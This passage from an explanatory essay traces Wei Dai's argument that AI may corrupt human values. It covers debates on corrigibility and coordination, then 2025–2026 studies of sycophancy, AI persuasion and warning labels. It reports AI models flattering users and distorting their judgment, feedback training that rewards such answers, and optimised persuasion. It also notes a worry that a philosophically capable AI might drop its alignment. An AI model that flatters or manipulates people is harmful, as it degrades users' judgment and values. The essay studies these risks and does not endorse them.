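- Researchers could learn more about how to deliberate well and what corrupts human values. Both people and AI systems could use the results.
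- Designers could build AI that is better at tasks such as helping people clarify what they want.
- Institutions and policies could reduce the pressure on people's values. The makers of potentially manipulative technology could choose safer default settings, which might matter a lot for users with no strong views about how their preferences should change.
- Very wise people could gain more influence, for example by acquiring resources or earning others' trust.

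Christiano expected AI systems to do far more of the research on human safety than humans in the long run, but thought a lot of damage could happen first. In effect, he accepted much of Dai's case about accidental corruption, since an AI could be intent-aligned while its users still needed protection. He nevertheless planned to keep working on intent alignment, where he had built up knowledge that was hard to pass on. He said he disagreed mildly with Dai about how important and tractable the different problems were. Dai wondered who would work on human safety if everyone qualified reasoned the same way.

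Dai also pointed out that Christiano's earlier argument that corrigibility reinforces itself seemed to rely on a single human who trains the AI, corrects it and supplies its preferences, rather than on separate trainers and users. Christiano replied that he usually pictured the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. In this setup, the overseer trains a system to answer questions such as what an agent should do to be corrigible to Alice, the customer it is working for, and the agent acts on the answers. The agent would be imperfectly corrigible to Alice because the engineers' motives are imperfect.

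Dai objected that "corrigible" no longer meant the same thing, because Google's AI would refuse to let Alice modify it, to show her its source code, or to tell her how to hack a bank. Dai thought it would be more accurate to call the AI helpful within the limits of Google's policies. For the same reason, Alice could not count on it to warn her if a Google product was changing her values.

Christiano had suggested making AI corrigible to idealized humans instead of real ones, and he thought amplification could produce such an AI. Dai still saw some tension between corrigibility and safety, because idealized humans might not be perfectly safe either, and an AI might be safer if it relied on a solution to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed. Corrigibility also seemed to conflict with transparency, and therefore with cooperation between AI systems.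 Dai didn't elaborate, but presumably an AI that must obey its overseer cannot prove to another AI what it will do next year. This conflict would complicate Dai's own suggestion that cooperation between AI systems might prevent damage from competition.

Shah doubted that an AI could work out what is good without relying on humans to make progress too, because people had tried for thousands of years and reached little consensus. Dai replied that all of that effort is a tiny fraction of the computation the universe could perform. He added that designers would only need to understand what doing philosophy consists of, a question few people had worked on, and the AI could then work out what is good. Dai was also pessimistic, but mainly because he thought someone would probably build an unsafe AI before anyone had developed these ideas.

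### Is coordination the better remedy?

In the November thread, Shah had argued that value corruption was mostly a social coordination problem. If an AI's operators agreed that they needed to solve metaphilosophy, a well-motivated AI would help them, and people who no longer had to worry about food or disease could take as long as they needed. If the operators did not agree, he was very pessimistic that the AI would raise the matter itself, so he favored persuading people, for instance by writing more publicly about a long period of deliberation before humanity uses the resources of space. He was weakly optimistic that this would work.

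Dai asked why the same optimism about coordination didn't also make AI motivation, the problem Shah considered urgent, less urgent. He argued that if humanity can coordinate well enough to prevent value corruption, it should also be able to delay AI until researchers have solved the motivation problem.

Shah offered two reasons for treating the cases differently. First, AI development is already under way, whereas people have few settled norms about how to use advanced AI, and the public tends to be cautious about new things. Second, people more easily accept limits that apply only in the future. A person may not mind waiting longer to go to Mars if they are about to get a hovercar, and a society might postpone colonizing space if automation is about to give everyone a life of leisure.

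Dai answered that AI development was also once new, and that a ban on it would once have applied only in the future. Dai asked whether it would have been reasonable then to put off alignment research because people could probably agree not to build AI, and what realistic global agreement would prevent both accidental corruption and deliberate manipulation. The first question is a strong reply to Shah's two reasons, since both had applied to AI and had not stopped its development. Shah had presented the reasons only as his best guesses at what lay behind an intuition, and said he wouldn't be surprised if someone quickly showed that they were wrong.

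He also doubted that technical work could do much. If it made the AI do something its operator would reject even after reflection, nobody would want to use it, and if the operator would approve, a well-motivated AI would do it anyway.

Dai gave two examples of what technical work could offer. The first was an AI at least as good at helping with philosophical questions as with technical ones. A user could ask it whether a new technology was likely to corrupt them, or whether a moving argument was good or merely manipulative. Shah's dilemma leaves out this case, because an AI can be willing to answer such questions but bad at answering them. The second example was to solve metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, and build the solution into the AI so that it could learn the user's actual values. The AI would keep those values even if the user became corrupted,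 and might later be able to restore them in the user. The user might resist by then, but could have agreed to this beforehand.

Dai thought technical work would be useful even if it failed, because policymakers are unlikely to accept very burdensome restrictions unless researchers have tried hard to solve the problem and can show that it is too difficult. Such an effort takes years, so Dai considered the work urgent even if coordination would eventually be the answer. Dai added that AI researchers and companies may have a moral responsibility to address problems they create, and Shah said this seemed true.

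In December, Shah also favored preventing conflict between AI systems. He would rather the world never reached a point where rival groups used aligned AI against one another, though he admitted that this seemed particularly difficult.

### Drexler's AI services

Dai had written partly in response to a draft by the engineer Eric Drexler that was circulating semi-privately. Drexler expected AI to develop as a large collection of services for particular tasks, which he called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. According to Dai, Drexler wrote privately, "I think that your two neglected problems are critically important". Dai was disappointed that the final version, published in 2019, had only three short paragraphs on human safety problems in hundreds of pages.

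Drexler framed the issue as a question of what people might choose to do with their new capabilities. Dai also worried that this framing could let developers assume the consequences were someone else's job. Dai preferred to ask how to design combined human-AI systems to minimize total risk.

A commenter thought Drexler's picture of a world of AI services was grounds for optimism. The commenter argued that such a world would already need services for testing and monitoring, and could add others to assess how disruptive a technology will be, how unsettled human values are on a question, or whether a plan closes off future options. Dai asked how anyone would build these assessment services, since there is little data on how new technologies affect people, and that data may not apply to the next technology. He thought a general-purpose reasoner might be able to make the assessments, but by the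 time one existed, AI would already have produced many technologies that were risky for people to face.

The commenter had no detailed design and was relying on the general trend for AI to take on more complex tasks. They expected complex services to combine simpler ones, much as amplification combines the answers to small questions. Dai accepted the comparison but worried that the services most important for safety would need many layers of simpler ones beneath them, or might be impossible to build this way. He added that the simpler services would arrive first and that it would be hard to restrict access to them while people waited for the rest, and the commenter agreed.

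## Later arguments and evidence, 2019 to 2026

### Human safety as a separate argument

A month after Dai's two posts, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo listed human safety problems as a separate reason to work on AI safety. His *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) sorted the reasons for this work into at least six arguments, each of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest. Dai's ideas were the main inspiration for the fourth, on human safety problems. The fifth was about people using AI carelessly or maliciously.

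Dai asked why Ngo had separated the two, since both concern unsafe humans. Ngo asked readers to imagine that a few unusually wise and kind people control the world, with an AI that follows their practical instructions but can't help them work out ethics. Ordinary carelessness and malice would no longer be the problem, but the fourth argument would still apply, because nobody knows of a form of government that is very likely to work well in the long term. Ngo's example involves only accidental corruption, since nobody in it uses AI to manipulate a rival.

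Dai also commented that Ngo's list left out an argument, and reposted it separately as *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019). Dai argued that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly, and that there seemed to be only five ways for that to happen.

1. People answer the important questions first and program the answers into AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, and AI uses the solution to find the answers.
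3. AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans or consults simulated ones.
4. Everyone agrees to pause technological progress for a very long period of reflection.
5. AI stays corrigible to its users, and enough of them care about getting philosophy right.

Dai expected something to go wrong on each path because of human safety problems, competition and the difficulty of coordination. A reader of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* thought it gave a good reason to put more effort into philosophy, but didn't prove that even a fairly good future required great progress. Dai replied that he saw few ways to solve the two neglected problems without such progress.

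Shah was most optimistic about the fifth path, since he still expected a corrigible AI to help cautious overseers with metaphilosophy. Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that is bad at philosophy won't help much. Developers might also neglect philosophical ability because the market pays more for technical ability.

Shah expected AI to have roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, since developers would produce it in a broadly similar way. Dai agreed this might happen but thought relying on it was risky, because nobody understands how humans became able to do philosophy. Shah called this a strong argument, and he removed his optimism from the newsletter because he had no good arguments for it.

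By late 2026, AI had solved several famous open problems in mathematics, where software can check a proof line by line. Philosophy has no comparable check, so these results fit Dai's worry about uneven progress but can't show whether AI's philosophical ability lags behind its mathematical ability, or by how much.

### People who don't want to reflect

The fifth path depends on people wanting to get moral questions right. In "Morality is Scary" (2021), Dai argued that alignment researchers were generalizing from themselves and from moral philosophers, who suspect they are confused and want to find out what is right. Dai thought most people's morality comes much more from competition for status. Such people might use a powerful AI to promote the views they already hold.

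Dai's "A broad basin of attraction around human values?" (2022) applied this to Christiano's hope that corrigibility would reinforce itself. The overseer and the AI form a system that starts with any distortions in the overseer's values. If the overseer has no interest in hearing arguments against their moral beliefs, an AI that does what they want may never raise any. Corrigibility would therefore be safe only if human values also tended to correct themselves.

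In 2025, a commenter proposed a way around the problem. Society would search the world for philosophical talent and let the people it found think about moral questions in isolation from public pressure, perhaps in twenty separate groups. A lottery would choose one group, and society would wait 30 years before acting on its conclusions, so that no group had much to gain from dishonesty. Another participant thought the plan would be unpopular and open to corruption. The plan also moves the problem from the AI to whichever institution controls it, which would need to have the right values.

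### Problems that decision makers don't see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Dai called a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't allow an AI's release while it remained unsolved. He argued that solving a legible problem brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible problems that these people don't see. He concluded that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. A few days later, he published a list of problems he had tried to make more legible, including power corrupting people.

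One commenter doubted that decision makers would hold back an AI even over a problem they understood. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. The objection weakens Dai's case for avoiding legible problems, because if companies would release the AI anyway, solving those problems would not bring the release forward much. It also weakens Dai's remedy, since leaders who ignore visible dangers may ignore value corruption even after someone explains it.

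The same commenter suggested leaving most philosophical problems until people have a corrigible AI to help with them. This works only if people's values survive the wait, and Dai has become more pessimistic about that. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai wrote that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. The reasoning goes back to the 2019 exchange with Shah, in which Dai wanted an AI that could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Dai thought solving metaphilosophy might take several decades or more, judging by the slow progress of metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics, and saw this as one reason for a long pause in AI development.

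Dai's case is strongest for moral arguments. A defender doesn't need a theory of philosophy to catch a false statistic or warn someone that a chatbot is trying to sell them something, and these partial defenses might prevent a lot of harm. Whether they would be enough depends on how AI persuades people.

Making AI better at philosophy could cause its own problems. In *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence*, Dai worried that an AI more competent than humans at philosophy and strategy might see little reason to stay aligned with them. One reply was that this worry treats AI systems as natural agents with their own standpoint. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai discussed AI "superpersuasion" and whether a good future requires people to converge on the same philosophical views or only requires well-designed institutions.

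### Flattery and borrowed judgment

A commenter on Dai's 2025 post had a more immediate worry, that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse. The commenter's main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI to give answers people rate highly. If some of those answers distort people's judgment, this training could produce the accidental corruption Dai described.

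In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, for chats that might lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The second category is close to Dai's value corruption. The researchers used AI models to classify the conversations and checked the classifications against human ratings.

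Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Users who handed over value judgments nearly always asked for a verdict, such as whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and rarely argued with the answer.

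Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that harm had already happened. They found that 0.048% of conversations showed someone adopting a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed someone acting against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments.

That last result is weak evidence on whether Dai was right. The method could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognized it and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed would probably feel that they now saw things more clearly. Even among users who had adopted distorted beliefs, most expressed continued belief rather than regret. The study also couldn't follow people across conversations, so it can't show how long any effect lasted.

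Its evidence about incentives is more useful. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion. A model that Anthropic trained to predict which answers are helpful, honest and harmless also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. In conversations that users submitted as feedback, these risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the AI, the users or the mix of people sending feedback had changed.

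In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattery itself changes people's judgment. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn chat with either a flattering AI or a more critical one.

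The people who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, a 25% difference. They were also 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply about an imaginary conflict. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made no significant difference. Across the experiments, people trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again.

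These experiments measured judgments and intentions after one exchange, not lasting values or actual apologies. Because they compared two kinds of AI, some of the difference may come from the critical AI persuading people that they were wrong. Still, they support an important part of Dai's first problem, which is that an AI can worsen someone's judgment by giving them an answer they like, even if no one intends to manipulate them.

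### AI that tries to persuade

Dai expected manipulation to be easy to learn because an attacker can measure success. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a policy position before and after.

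The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. In later conversations, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies for each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For open-source models, this increased the average change in attitude by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. One small model that can run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points. The feedback Dai described therefore does help an attacker, but by itself it did not produce anything like irresistible persuasion.

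The AI was more persuasive when instructed to use many facts and evidence than when instructed to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Most of its factual claims were accurate, but the methods that made it more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to focus on information, compared with 78% otherwise.

This makes it harder to solve Dai's problem of telling manipulation from useful information. If the most effective persuasion consists largely of relevant facts, a defender can't simply block it. But fact-checking could remove some of the worst material without any progress in metaphilosophy. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it did not become significantly more persuasive, so accurate AI may persuade people just as well.

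*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. AI changed attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received further coaching, which suggests that the advantage comes mostly from how much AI can say.

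One experiment measured behavior by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Talking to AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, while talking to professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

The effects faded. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the change in attitudes remained after a month. In the 2026 study, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers followed up five to ten months later, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

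This is somewhat reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about an AI that someone talks to every day. Political attitudes also aren't the same as values. A person can change their mind about a housing policy because they learned something about rents, and still care about the same things.

The experiment closest to testing values was much smaller. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that talked about something unrelated to morality.

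Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts that the chatbot had defended fell from 7.5 on a nine-point scale before the conversation to 7.0 right after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings rose when the chatbot argued for stricter judgments and did not change significantly after the unrelated conversations. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues took to mean that the participants hadn't noticed the persuasion.

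The title claims more than the experiment can show. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low. High and low ratings tend to move toward the middle when people repeat them, even without persuasion. Teng and colleagues report analyses that rule this out as the explanation, but a larger experiment that randomly assigned the direction of the chatbot's argument would be more convincing. People may also have changed their views of particular acts rather than the values behind those views. The overall effect on how severely they wanted to punish the acts had disappeared after two weeks.

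### A warning as a defense

If Dai is right, defending people should be harder than persuading them. The 2026 comparison with human experts gives this some support. People's sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

But a simple defense worked better than Dai's argument might suggest. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning before they talked to an AI about politics. The warning explained that developers or users can instruct AI to persuade, and that it may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Telling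 people which side the AI would argue for added no significant protection. The warning didn't significantly reduce participants' trust in AI generally.

The measurements came right after the conversation, so it isn't clear how long the protection lasts or whether people stop noticing a warning they see every day. Teng and colleagues cite a less hopeful study, in which biased AI writing assistants changed people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias.

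Orchinik and Rand also didn't test whether the warning helped people tell good arguments from bad ones. The warning may have made them resist both, which would be a mild version of the isolation Dai feared would stop people from learning anything. Orchinik and Rand recommend testing whether warnings can reduce the influence of manipulative AI while preserving the benefits of accurate AI.

An attacker could also adapt by testing messages on people who have seen the warning and keeping those that still work. In Dai's original example, Bob had his own AI to defend him against Alice's, but participants in all of these persuasion experiments had no AI defending them.
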